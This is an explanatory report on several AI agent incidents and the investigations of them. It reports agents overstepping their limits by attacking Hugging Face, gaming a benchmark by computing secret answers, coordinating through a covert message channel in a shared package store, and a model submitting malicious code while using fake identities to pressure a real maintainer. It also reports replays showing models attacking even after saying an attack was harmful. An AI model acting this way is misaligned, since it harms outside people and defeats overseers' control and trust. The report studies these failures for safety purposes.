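*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a much larger incident at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all used the same internal store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave messages there. Within about five days, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and gained access to private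 data. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the benchmark. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for other ways to pass. They soon worked out how to calculate the secret answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had already calculated.

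Several changes might have prevented the attack or made it smaller:

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Only solvable tasks | Far fewer agents looking for ways to cheat |
| A package store that agents could not write to | No main message board, though some agents also found other channels |
| Accurate information about the scorer | Little reason to attack Hugging Face, but probably more successful cheating |
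| A model that refuses to join attacks | At most a small attack, since the damage depended on many agents working together |

These judgements are based on the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model, so they could not replay its runs with one thing changed.

However, OpenAI did test one change by accident. Agents were already exchanging messages through the package store in June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on a security weakness in the store, and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within a day. New agents could therefore discover the channel without the old messages, as long as they could write to a shared store.

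Tests of single agents could have revealed part of the danger. A tester could have given one agent an impossible task to see whether it cheated, and used a fake message board to see whether it joined an attack in progress. Of the 533 agents active on the real board during the attack, more than 90% joined, although they realised it was out of scope and unethical. A handful of runs would probably have exposed the problem if the test had reproduced those conditions reasonably well.

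Such a test would not have shown what the agents could achieve together. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a useful way into a system. A tester who runs 300 agents separately has a 74% chance of seeing none succeed. If 1,200 agents share their discoveries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%, and all of them can then use what it found. At OpenAI, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for the others.

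Agents in a group also did things that would make no sense for an agent working alone. Some ran experiments because the results might help others, even though the experiments would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent coordinated the work of hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

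Anthropic later simulated a simplified version of the incident with one agent at a time and a board of instructions supposedly left by other agents. None of the eight production Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs. This is useful evidence that a habit of cheating can lead to worse behaviour, but it gives little indication of how a thousand connected agents would behave, even if each ran on a model that passed.

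### A real maintainer in AISI's test

At the end of July, AISI discovered an incident in one of its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run two hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

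In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but noted that this sometimes depended on people being vigilant.

AISI listed several faults on its own side. In some runs, a prompt error led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no real-time monitor. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions, so fixing the prompt would not have been enough.

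To study the model's part, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They first inserted up to 16 clarifications into the harness's summary of the earlier steps, including statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator supplied the tool results, so nothing reached the internet. In separate copies of the run, they stopped the model and asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

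With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16, it continued the attack, counting preparation as well as execution, in all 25 replays, which puts the true rate above about 89%. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 replays. The explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than facts about the victim, though with so few replays, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

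The same gap between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models in the main comparison. They often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. For some of them, the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed clear evidence of the gap. Even so, a tester who relied on questions alone would have rated several of these models much safer than they were.

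The summary is another component that can go wrong. The original summaries from AISI's incident described real people as "personas", and the researchers had to replace such words with neutral ones before starting their experiments. In Anthropic's incident, the share of answers in which Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible effect on the real world fell abruptly to almost zero after the harness first summarized its history, then jumped to about 40% after the second summary. But Mythos 5 still attacked the maintainer when given an accurate summary, so correcting this component alone would not have prevented the attack.

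### How much a replay can show

A replay is better evidence of a cause than the model's own explanation, but this one is seriously limited because the record already contained many steps towards the attack. Anthropic's experiment with the scope reminder suggests that a model's recent actions strongly influence its next one. Järviniemi and colleagues showed that it was hard to stop Mythos 5 at that point by telling it about the victim, but the same information might have had more effect at the start of the task.

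Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also built 100 simulated hacking tasks in which the agent could attack an outsider. Anthropic had built a similar simulation for its own investigation. The percentages below are the share of runs in which the model misbehaved. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including creating a fake identity, while Järviniemi and colleagues counted attempts to deliver malicious code.

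| Model | Anthropic's simulation | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in both simulations, which is good evidence that the model contributed to the incidents. The numbers differ too much to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. In both simulations, another language model created the situation as the run went along, and Anthropic says its version actively tried to provoke bad behaviour.

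The newer Claude models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, which may explain some of their improvement. But in Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

Counts from the real incidents don't provide a general rate either. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in about 23,500, but the runs reviewed covered many models and exercises, and Claude did not always reach the open internet. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate applies to a difficult hacking task with open internet access and no hacking safeguards. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier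 agent had left behind.

The incidents show that these combinations of model, tools and environment can cause real attacks. A developer with a similar combination has good reason to test for such attacks, even without knowing how often they occur in ordinary work.

### When one level takes the blame

AISI's incident shows that closing the connection and checking the next environment more carefully would not have been enough, though that would have been the obvious remedy if Anthropic had kept to its July diagnosis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in that incident. Many useful agents need such access, so their builders can't rely on a closed network.

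Blaming only the model would be just as unwise. The next model may have a different weakness, and AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. In AISI's simulation, when Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, it usually cited a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. These obstacles prevented attacks that the model's own judgement should have prevented, and an easier environment would probably have led to more attacks.

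The choice of level also affects who looks responsible. A model developer has an interest in blaming the harness, while an organisation that runs a test has an interest in blaming the model. Anthropic's change of mind is fairly credible because it moved towards a conclusion worse for its own product. AISI's October study covers only the model, which could give a one-sided picture to readers who have not seen AISI's August account of its own mistakes.

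Outside investigators at OpenAI worked under considerable restrictions. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report, although Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. OpenAI also added the question of whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. This was reasonable, and the investigators found that it had, but the investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the material. They noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected it.

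Even a correct finding that the model failed does not explain why it failed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it has not found a single root cause.

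Outsiders could not have learned of that decision by replaying the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Hugging Face investigation covered neither question.
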